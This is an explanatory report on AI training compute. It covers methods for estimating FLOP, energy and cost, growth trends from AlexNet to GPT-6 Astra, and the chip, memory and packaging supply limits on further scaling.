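# Compute, capital and energy as limits on AI progress: what trends in training compute show

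## What training compute is and what it takes in chips, money and electricity

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude is a large mathematical function whose output depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers set these numbers by training the model. Software repeatedly feeds the model text or other data, compares its predictions with the data, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. These steps are carried out as additions and multiplications, and training compute is the total number used to train one model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or one multiplication. FLOP/s means operations per second and measures a chip's speed. Frontier models are those with the most training compute at the time of their release. Recent ones took around 10²⁶ FLOP each, a 1 followed by 26 zeros,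 according to Ostrovsky in *What you need to know about AI energy use*.

Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps public databases of AI models, chips and data centers. Developers achieved this growth by using more chips, money and electricity, which come from different suppliers and expand at different rates. Much of the argument about the future of AI is therefore about which input will run short first and whether progress will stop when it does. Progress may continue, because developers also find methods that reach the same performance with less compute, but it is unclear how far better methods could go without more hardware.

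Developers want more compute because its effect on models has been unusually predictable. In 2017 Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu found that the errors of neural networks fell along smooth curves as the networks learned from more data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how the performance of language models depends on training compute and model size as well as on data. They found that the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, falls in proportion to C^(−α), where C is training compute and α is about 0.05. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89, and the next 11% cut takes another tenfold increase. Researchers call such relations scaling laws. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the earlier guidance on using more compute, showing that developers should enlarge the model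 and its training data in equal proportion. Scores on particular tests follow compute less regularly than the loss does, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, conclude that more compute in initial training continues to improve models, even though a growing part of the improvement comes from techniques that developers apply afterwards.

### Two ways to estimate the compute of a run

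Developers often leave the compute of a model out of their publications, and outsiders then have to reconstruct it. If they know the hardware, they can multiply:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds of training

Training one model on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 100 days takes about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming 40% utilisation, which is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves in practice. Each H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and 100 days are 8.64 million seconds, so the total is 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million. That is about 16 times the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and which *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) estimates at 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The H100 came out in 2022 and became so common that analysts now add up chips of different kinds in H100-equivalents, where one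 unit is the computing capacity of one H100.

A chip's peak rate depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. For 16-bit numbers, NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second, but notes that this assumes a shortcut that skips zeros. Ordinary training can't use the shortcut, so its peak is half as high, or about 10¹⁵ operations per second. With 8-bit numbers the peak doubles, and each operation counts the same toward the total even though it is less precise. Patel and Nishball calculate that 100,000 H100s using 8-bit numbers could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days at 35% utilisation.

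Utilisation is harder to know from outside. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and in a large cluster some part is always failing. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* lists published rates from 25% for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. The example run would total 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 30% utilisation and 4.3 × 10²⁶ at 50%.

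The other method ignores the hardware and counts the operations that the model itself requires:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of a word. To process one token, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. It then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more. Our 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be enough to train a model with 1.7 trillion parameters on 34 trillion tokens of text, or a smaller model on proportionally more text. Many current models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network, so only the active parameters count in this calculation.

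The factor of 6 is a rule of thumb. The original 2017 Transformer, the ancestor of today's language models, had 213 million parameters and trained on about 7.5 billion tokens, so the rule gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A layer-by-layer count in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its model database, gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸. Most of the gap comes from the tables that turn words into numbers, which hold many parameters but do no arithmetic. In a model thousands of times larger, these tables hold a much smaller share of the parameters, so they affect the estimate far less.

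Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has the details, because this doesn't require guessing utilisation. When a developer discloses neither hardware nor design, its researchers sometimes infer compute from the model's test scores. They give every estimate an error range, which is a factor of 3 in either direction for estimates they label "confident", 10 for "likely" and about 31 for "speculative". The GPT-4 estimate is speculative because it relies on secondhand reports of the chips and the training time. The estimate for a single model can therefore be far from the true value. A trend across many models and several orders of magnitude is more reliable, provided the errors are not all in the same direction.

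### From operations to megawatts and dollars

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the equipment around it draws about as much again. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.03 in its estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, to cover processors, switches and other hardware. For 100,000 chips, that gives 142 megawatts (MW) of IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware. Patel and Nishball add up the components and reach about 150 MW. Cooling and electrical losses add roughly a fifth to Epoch AI's figure, bringing the whole site to about 170 MW, of which the chips account for 41%. Epoch AI finds almost exactly the same ratio of site power to chip power for a newer generation of Nvidia systems.

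Megawatts and gigawatts (GW; 1 GW is 1,000 MW) measure power, the rate at which a site draws electricity. Energy is power multiplied by time, measured here in gigawatt-hours (GWh). The average draw during training is about three quarters of the peak, so the example site runs at about 128 MW for 2,400 hours and uses about 307 GWh. Seattle uses around 9,000 GWh a year, an average of 1 GW, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The run would therefore use about as much electricity as Seattle does in twelve days. Using half the chips for twice as long would halve the power but take the same energy. A site needs enough power to host a run at all, but the electricity bill depends mostly on the energy used.

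At the 7.8 cents per kilowatt-hour that Patel and Nishball use, 307 GWh of electricity cost $24 million. The hardware costs far more, and its cost can be stated as the full purchase price or as the training run's share of it. Patel and Nishball put the servers of such a cluster at more than $4 billion, which somebody has to pay before training starts. But the cluster can train other models or serve users after the 100 days, so only part of its price belongs to the run.

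*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) calculates that part from the rate at which chips lose value as better ones appear. It puts the loss at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten), so a chip is worth 72% of its price after one year. In its formula, the cost of a run is the value of the hardware at the start, times the length of the run in years, times 0.32 (0.14 × ln 10). For new servers worth $4 billion and a 100-day run, this comes to about $350 million. Renting the chips would cost more. The run takes 240 million chip-hours (100,000 chips for 2,400 hours). At about $2 an hour for an H100, the middle of the range that Epoch AI assumes for Grok 4, the total is $480 million, including electricity.

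So the same run costs $350 million, $480 million or more than $4 billion, depending on how cost is defined. The price of the cluster affects who can compete and how much capital they need, while the cost of the run affects whether the model can pay for itself. The gap between the two was proportionally larger for GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues estimate that its hardware cost $800 million to acquire, while the final run cost $40 million, counting energy and the share of the hardware's value it used up.

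Grok 4 was a training run of nearly this size. Epoch AI estimates that it took 246 million H100-hours, 310 GWh and $490 million. The energy and cost are close to those in the example, which suggests that the scale is realistic, but the match isn't an independent check because the example uses several of the same conversion factors. Epoch AI's estimate of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is harder to reconcile with the chip-hours. The chips would have had to run at 57% of their 16-bit peak, above the usual range of 30 to 50%. xAI may have used 8-bit numbers for part of the work, or one of the estimates may be off. Both estimates rest largely on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI calls vague.

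### The final run, research compute and the stock of chips

All these figures describe the final training run, which produces the model a company releases. Before it, developers run smaller experiments, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. Research compute includes this work and the final run, but not inference for users, which means running finished models to answer their requests. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared spending on final runs with total research compute spending at three companies. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. At two much smaller Chinese developers, which had disclosed their spending when they went public, the shares were 12.3% (Z.ai) and 22.6% (MiniMax). These estimates have wide error bars. They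 are also shares of spending, and because experiments tend to keep chips less busy than final runs do, the final run's share of operations is probably larger.

Which compute counts as part of training a model is partly a matter of convention. The European Union needs a rule because obligations under its AI Act depend in part on a model's training compute. In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) tells developers of the largest models to count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including samples they discarded. They may leave out safety tests and any work that improved the model only through what people learned from it. This excludes most exploratory research, although the model could not exist without it.

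The stock of compute can also be confused with new compute. The stock is the capacity of all AI chips in existence, while new compute is the capacity of the chips sold in a given quarter or year. By late 2025 customers had received roughly 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, so the example cluster would be less than 1% of the stock. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Each was worth about 2.5 H100s, so one supplier added 2 million H100-equivalents in three months, more than an eighth of the late-2025 stock. The two quantities also grow at different rates. If sales stopped growing, the stock would still rise by the same amount every quarter.

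### Growth factors and doubling times

Some sources express growth as a yearly factor, others as a doubling time or in orders of magnitude per year. For a quantity that grows by a factor g each year, the doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln g. With g = 5 this is 12 × 0.693 / 1.609, or 5.2 months. The number of orders of magnitude per year is the base-10 logarithm of g, here 0.7. Applied to three trends from Epoch AI, the conversions are:

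| Trend | Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 125× |
| Computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months | 0.40 | 16× |
| Computing capacity per dollar of chips, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 0.17 | 3.3× |

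If training compute keeps growing 5× a year and quarterly chip sales keep growing 2.5× a year, a frontier run will double in size each year relative to the supply of new chips, growing eightfold in three years. Longer runs or better utilisation could make up part of the difference, but the rest would have to come from chips that now do other work.

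## The growth of training compute since 2010 and what it was made of

The estimate of fivefold growth a year is the latest in a series that began in 2018 with a rate more than twice as high. In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez chose systems that were relatively well known, had used a lot of compute for their time and were described in enough detail to estimate that compute. They plotted each system's compute on a logarithmic scale against its date and drew the best-fitting straight line, whose slope is the growth rate. Later studies have used the same basic method. In the 2018 data, compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew 11.5× a year. The line started at AlexNet, an image-recognition network that University of Toronto researchers published in 2012. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, was near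 the end of the line and used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet.

AlexNet's developers reported that training took five to six days on two gaming graphics cards. Each card could perform 1.58 trillion operations a second, and Amodei and Hernandez assumed 33% utilisation, which gives a total of about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Counting the operations in the network gave an estimate only 7% lower. Amodei and Hernandez aimed to be right within a factor of 2 or 3.

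OpenAI later extended the data back to 1959 and found that training compute had doubled about every two years until 2012. This matches Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at roughly that rate, so compute had grown about as fast as chips improved. After 2012 researchers also began to use many more chips at once.

### Why the 2018 rate did not last

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 "milestone" systems from 1952 to 2022, compared with the 15 that Amodei and Hernandez used. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that training compute doubled every 21 months before 2010. From 2010 on, it doubled every 5.7 months, or grew 4.3× a year, across 72 systems of ordinary size. They assigned another 16 systems, starting with DeepMind's AlphaGo in late 2015, to a separate trend two to three orders of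 magnitude higher. These systems came from large companies with large budgets, and their compute doubled more slowly, every 9.9 months (interval 7.7 to 17.1). The researchers chose the systems for the higher trend by intuition, then found a statistical threshold that justified the choice, and wrote that they were not confident in the distinction.

Most of the gap between 3.4 and 5.7 months comes from the period each study covered. When Sevilla and colleagues fitted only their systems from AlexNet to the end of 2017, they got 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's result. Growth in the compute used to train the largest models then stalled. They cite Alex Lyzhov, who calculated in 2021 that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, GPT-3 would have needed nearly 600 times as much.

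AlphaGo Zero is an awkward yardstick, though, because estimates of its training compute differ by a factor of about 200. The 2018 estimate implies about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, while Epoch AI's current table of notable models lists 6.5 × 10²⁰ without explaining the difference. The newer figure may leave out the simulated games, which took up most of the system's training compute. The table shows the stall even without AlphaGo Zero. Google's translation system GNMT reached 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in September 2016, after growth of 11× a year since AlexNet. By August 2019, the highest figure in the table was 8.7 × 10²¹, only 1.3 times as much.

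A plausible reason is that the early growth came from using compute that was already available. According to OpenAI, most of the large results of 2012 to 2014 used between one and eight graphics processors, and those of the next two years used between 10 and 100. Going from two processors to 60 takes a modest order from a supplier, while the same 30-fold increase from 100,000 requires 3 million. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI suggested in 2024 that experiments before 2018 had been small relative to the available compute, and that going beyond about 10²² FLOP required large dedicated clusters and better hardware. They were not confident in this explanation, but it fits the timing and would mean that the 2018 rate reflected a one-time catch-up.

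### The present estimates

By 2024 Sevilla and Roldán had three times as many compute estimates as in 2022. They dropped the split made by intuition and instead counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten with the most training compute at its release. The training compute of these models grew 5.3× a year between 2010 and May 2024. A line with one bend fitted better than a straight one in all 1,000 random resamples of the data. With the bend around 2018, growth after it was 4.2× a year (90% interval 3.6–4.9×). This result excludes AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, and including them lowers the rate after the bend to 3.3×.

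Training compute for language models seemed to be growing much faster, at 9.5× a year from mid-2017. Much of that growth was catching up with game-playing and vision systems, which had been larger. Language models reached the frontier around mid-2020, about when GPT-3 came out, and growth among the ten largest then slowed to 5.0× a year (3.1–7.3×). Sevilla and Roldán recommended summarizing growth for both notable and frontier models as 4–5× a year.

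Epoch AI now publishes two growth rates for training compute. The first covers notable models, which qualify through more than 1,000 citations, a record result on a recognised benchmark, historical importance or wide use. The headline rate for 428 such models since 2010 is 4.4× a year, although the regression table on the same page gives 4.7× (4.3–5.2×). Compute varies widely even among notable models released at about the same time. Grok 4 and Google DeepMind's weather model FGN came out within a month of each other in mid-2025, but Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and FGN about 10²², a 50,000-fold difference. The second rate, which is the one people usually quote, is 5× a year since 2020 (90% interval 4–6×) and covers only language models that were among the five largest. At 5× a year, compute would have grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, compared with about 2,800-fold at 4× and 28,000-fold at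 6×.

One way to compare the estimates is to project each growth rate from GPT-3 (3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, May 2020) to March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Estimate | Models | Period | Growth per year | Projection for GPT-4 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 15 well-known large runs | 2012–2017 | 11.5× | 2.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 72 of ordinary size | 2010–2022 | 4.3× | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
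| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 16 large-scale | 2015–2022 | 2.3× | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest at release | 2018–2024 | 4.2× | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Epoch AI, now | 428 notable | 2010–2025 | 4.7× | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Epoch AI, now | Five largest language models | since 2020 | 5× | 2.8 × 10²⁵ |

OpenAI's rate overestimates GPT-4's training compute by a factor of 14, and the large-scale trend of 2022 underestimates it by a factor of 6. The last three rows come close, as expected, because GPT-4 was in their data. Sevilla and Roldán also ran a fairer test using only models from before GPT-3. In that data, training compute grew 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× for frontier models, which would have put GPT-4 between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The true figure is well inside that range, but the range spans almost a factor of 9 after less than three years of extrapolation.

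### From AlexNet to GPT-6 Astra

The compute figures below come from Epoch AI's table of notable models, except for the last, which is a rough calculation from press reports.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Average growth per year since AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | |
| GNMT (Google) | September 2016 | 6.6 × 10²¹ | 11× |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 5.8× |
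| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 5.1× |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 5.4× |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google DeepMind) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 5.2× |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 5.2× |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 5.1× |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | about 10²⁷ | 4.7× |

Training Grok 4 took about a billion times as much compute as training AlexNet. Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run in September 2026, more than a year after Grok 4's release.

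OpenAI has not published GPT-6 Astra's training compute or, as Artificial Analysis notes, its size. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, identified them as Grace Blackwell systems, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives the run's length as 90 to 120 days, without naming a source. Each chip can perform at most about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them would perform between 8 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP in that time.

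The true total could easily be twice as high. OpenAI may have used 8-bit numbers for part of the work. According to 吕 (2026), in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, an OpenAI research executive also tied the 100,000 chips specifically to pre-training, the initial phase in which a model learns to predict text. Any compute used in later phases would add to the total.

If these reports are right, Astra used more training compute than Grok 4, but the increase was smaller than the trend would suggest. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would give about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, three times the estimate for Astra. OpenAI's largest known runs grew by about 3.0× a year between GPT-4 and Astra, and the rate would be only 3.7× even if Astra used 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Another developer may have trained a larger model without announcing it. Huang has said that 400,000 chips will be available for OpenAI's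 next model, though he gave no date. A run as long as Astra's on all of them would use about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

### How much the recent estimates can bear

GPT-3's developers published its parameter count and the amount of text it learned from, so anyone could calculate its training compute. Developers have disclosed much less about most leading models since GPT-4. In early 2025 Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to an update to Mollick's article that Willison (2025) quotes. Epoch AI used such comments on cost to estimate the model's training compute at 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶.

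When a developer discloses nothing about a model's training compute, Epoch AI's researchers can estimate it from test scores. For each test, they fit a curve relating compute to score for models with known compute and read off the compute that matches the new model's score, then take the median across tests. When they tried the method on models whose compute they already knew, the average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. They don't apply it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because these score higher for a given amount of training. As a result, OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro are on Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP without a compute figure, and none of them is in the table behind the notable-model trend.

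Epoch AI's training compute figures for the same model sometimes differ widely. One of Epoch AI's pages lists GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and another lists it at 2.1 × 10²⁶. The two values for Grok 3 are 4.6 × 10²⁶ and 3.5 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI has projected that about 30 notable models will have passed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, but developers disclose so little that it may be impossible to check that count.

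Reinforcement learning makes the totals even less certain. A model attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers, and the software adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. This is part of post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after pre-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that, until recently, post-training used about a hundredth as much compute as pre-training for most language models, so it hardly mattered whether an estimate included it. The article cites an estimate that developers could at the time increase reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months. Growing at that rate from 1%, it would equal pre-training compute within eight months. An estimate that multiplies parameters by pre-training tokens would then miss half of the total. If training compute doubles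 every 5.2 months, missing half of it is equivalent to missing a little over five months of growth.

The same change gave developers a reason to use less training compute. Epoch AI researchers estimate that the new techniques can match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. For example, they suggest that $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training can match a model that would otherwise have taken $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. They think OpenAI did this with GPT-5, which came out in August 2025 and very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Every previous GPT model had used more than its predecessor. Scaling up post-training on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and more experiments, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. Including experiments,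 GPT-5 probably used more compute in total than GPT-4.5.

Chips were scarce as well. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, published in the AI newsletter Transformer, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy at least 200,000 of them, and probably more. Committing around half of its chips for three months would have left too few for users and experiments. Josh You expected no pre-training run of that size until 2027, but Astra seems to have reached or come close to it in 2026. The Epoch AI article had also predicted that OpenAI's next major model would use more compute than GPT-4.5, and Astra is reportedly the company's largest training project so far.

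GPT-5 was not unusual among leading models. According to the same article, most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Models such as Grok 3 and Grok 4 kept raising the compute record, but the largest models were often not the best. The trend in the largest training runs therefore shows the most compute anyone was willing to put into one model. For years at a time, this can differ from the compute used to train the models people prefer.

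Errors in the estimates affect a short trend much more than a long one. If the figures for the newest models were all off by a factor of 3 in the same direction, a measured growth rate of 5× a year could really be anywhere from 4.0× to 6.2× over a five-year period, and from 2.9× to 8.7× over a two-year period. The evidence for growth of roughly 4–6× a year since 2020 is therefore fairly strong, but it doesn't show whether growth has slowed since 2024. The available information about GPT-5 and Astra suggests that it has, at least at OpenAI.

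### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

The compute used in a training run grows with the number of chips, their speed, their utilisation and the length of the run, and these growth factors multiply. AlexNet trained on two graphics cards for about five and a half days. Four years later, Google's image network Xception trained on 60 faster cards for 30 days. It used 30 times as many chips, each about 5.4 times as fast, for about 5.5 times as long, which multiplies to about 880 times the compute.

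Epoch AI has fitted separate trends to the number of chips, the length of training runs and the speed of each chip for models that have been among the ten largest since 2018. The number of chips grew 1.69× a year, run length 1.53× and chip speed 1.41×. Their product is 3.6× a year, below the 4.2× that Epoch AI measures for training compute directly. The figures differ because developers disclose different details about different models, so each trend is based on a different subset. For models with all three values, the product grew 4.3× a year. Utilisation may also have grown 1.1× a year, but only 22 models have a figure for it.

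Because the factors multiply, their shares of the growth are calculated from logarithms. More chips account for about 40%, longer runs for 33% and faster chips for 27%. This ranking is not very firm, because the estimates depend on the data used. Counting the five largest models instead of the ten largest raises the share from more chips to 48%, and starting the data in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the growth in chip speed from 1.4× to 1.6× a year. For language models since 2020, Epoch AI finds that run length has grown 1.4× a year. Run length will probably stop growing first, since developers planning a run much longer than nine months would do better to start later with improved chips and methods.

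Growth between particular models can differ considerably from the average. GPT-4 reportedly trained on about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Astra used about four times as many chips, each roughly eight times as fast with 16-bit numbers, and by Infobae's account its run was only slightly longer. Assuming a small gain in utilisation as well, training compute grew by a factor of about 40 in three and a half years. Faster chips supplied more than half of that growth and longer runs almost none. The details of both runs are secondhand, but the calculation shows that a developer can keep scaling for some years while barely lengthening its runs, provided that new generations of chips arrive.

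In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) measured how the machines that host training runs have grown, using public data on about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. Each system had AI chips on a single campus and at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. They calculated the trends from 57 systems that ranked among the ten fastest when they started operating.

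The performance of these leading systems grew 2.5× a year (90% interval 2.4–2.7×). The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew about 1.6× a year, which together account for this growth. Hardware cost rose 1.9× a year and power 2.0×, both more slowly than performance because newer chips deliver more computation per dollar and per watt. Performance per watt improved 1.34× a year, almost entirely through better chips, since cooling and power conversion already wasted little energy.

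In early 2019 the leading system was Summit, a US government supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It had 27,648 chips, needed 13 MW of power and cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars. By March 2025 the leading system was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips, needed about 300 MW and had an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion. Colossus had about 7 times as many chips as Summit, needed 23 times the power, cost 35 times as much and had more than 50 times the performance.

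Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs, so one secret cluster could change the ranking in any year. Governments also publish more about their systems than companies do, and the leading government and university systems grew 1.9× a year, compared with 2.7× for company systems. The overall growth rate of 2.5× a year may therefore understate growth among the companies that train frontier models.

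The 2.5× annual growth in machine performance is consistent with the 4–5× growth in training compute. Counting only company systems and using each chip's fastest number format, Pilz and colleagues found that performance grew 3.0× a year. Multiplying this by 1.4× for longer runs gives 4.2×, the same as Epoch AI's estimate for frontier models since 2018. Pilz and colleagues also found that the largest company systems consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required. Developers could therefore have trained considerably larger models, but only by taking chips away from experiments and users.

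Since March 2025, the largest sites have grown faster than the trend of 2.5× a year. At that rate, a leading system of 200,000 H100-equivalents would have grown to about 930,000 by November 2026. Epoch AI now estimates that Colossus 2, in Memphis, has 1.5 million, which implies growth of about 3.3× a year since the first Colossus. Over roughly the same period, the compute used in the largest known training run only about doubled, from Grok 4 to Astra.

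## How many AI chips can be made

Sites such as Colossus 2 can grow only as fast as manufacturers supply them with chips. An AI chip combines logic, the silicon that does the arithmetic, with fast memory that feeds it data. Few companies can make either part or join the two in one package, and a shortage of logic, memory or packaging capacity limits how many chips can be finished.

### From design to server

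Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI. Google and Amazon, which design chips mainly for their own data centers, account for much of the rest, and AMD also sells AI chips. All four companies outsource manufacturing. Google designs the general architecture of its TPUs, while Broadcom does the detailed physical design and orders production. Nvidia has released a new generation about every two years: Hopper (which includes the H100) in late 2022, Blackwell in late 2024 and Rubin in 2026.

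Nearly all the orders go to TSMC in Taiwan, which makes about 90% of the world's most advanced logic chips. It prints circuits onto wafers, thin discs of silicon, and cuts each wafer into dozens of AI chip dies. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. New factories take time even for TSMC. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company announced an extra factory for its 3-nanometre process, one of its newest, with production due in the first half of 2028. TSMC has finished the building for its second Arizona factory but is still installing machines there, and it expects to start production in the third quarter of 2027.

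The memory next to the logic is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of ordinary memory dies. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it. TSMC then sets the logic and the memory stacks side by side on a thin, very densely wired layer of silicon, using a packaging technique called CoWoS.

Packaging was the first step to run short. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the four American designers took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC could expand packaging much faster than a wafer factory, and the shortage eased during 2025. Capacity grew from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 70,000 at the end of 2025, and industry analysts expect about 100,000 by the end of 2026.

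Companies such as Dell and Supermicro build most of the servers that hold the finished chips, and Nvidia assembles some. Most Blackwell chips go into racks of 72, which cost $3.2–3.5 million each, or $44,000–49,000 per chip, compared with $30,000–40,000 for the chip alone. Nvidia had trouble manufacturing these racks, but assembly is far less concentrated than the earlier steps. Epoch AI assumes about ten weeks pass between the completion of a logic wafer and the sale of the chip, so a shortage of components reduces sales within a quarter or so.

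AI already uses a much larger share of the supply of some components than of others. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates of the four designers' shares with its supply figures. The packaging totals are based on the assumption that capacity rose steadily between year-end estimates.

| Component | Supply in 2024 | Supply in 2025 | Growth | Used by the four designers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
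| Advanced logic (TSMC's 3 and 5 nm wafers) | 2.2 million | 3.4 million | 1.5× | about 12% |
| HBM (sales) | $18 billion | $35 billion | 1.9× | over 90% |
| CoWoS packaging (wafers) | 310,000 | 645,000 | 2.1× | over 90% |

Logic chip capacity grew the slowest but limited AI the least, because phones and PCs used most of it and AI companies could outbid phone and PC makers. HBM memory and CoWoS packaging have few other uses, so AI companies had to wait for new capacity. The logic capacity they can still take from phones and PCs is now shrinking as Rubin and other new chips move to the 3-nanometre process. In October 2026 TSMC's management said that demand for AI chips was still far above supply, according to Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026).

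### The memory shortage

HBM became the main bottleneck in 2025, even though new US export controls had just closed the Chinese market to its makers. Samsung alone had shipped about 7 million stacks to Chinese buyers in December 2024, shortly before the controls took effect. American demand more than made up for the lost sales, partly because newer chips carry much more memory. An H100 has 80 GB, while a B300, the later version of Blackwell, has 288 GB. According to the chip speeds listed in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, the B300 performs 8-bit arithmetic about 2.5 times as fast as Nvidia's Hopper chips. It therefore uses 115 GB for each H100-equivalent of computing power, 44% more than the H100.

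By the second half of 2025, the four designers were using nearly all the world's HBM. Their spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Epoch AI calculates that memory rose from 52% of the component cost of an AI chip in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025.

In 2026 all three suppliers were effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and even for the ASML machines to equip them. These offers suggest that customers have plenty of money but suppliers can't expand production quickly. Memory makers can shift wafers from ordinary memory to HBM, but that leaves less memory for phones and computers. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October that more expensive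 components were weighing on consumer markets.

The number of AI chips that can be made depends fairly directly on the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In its report on Huawei's chips, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will sell 5.9 million AI chips in 2026 and assumes that the company takes 52% of the world's HBM. At 288 GB each, those chips would need 1.7 billion GB. That implies a world supply of about 3.3 billion GB, enough for roughly 11 million such chips across all designers.

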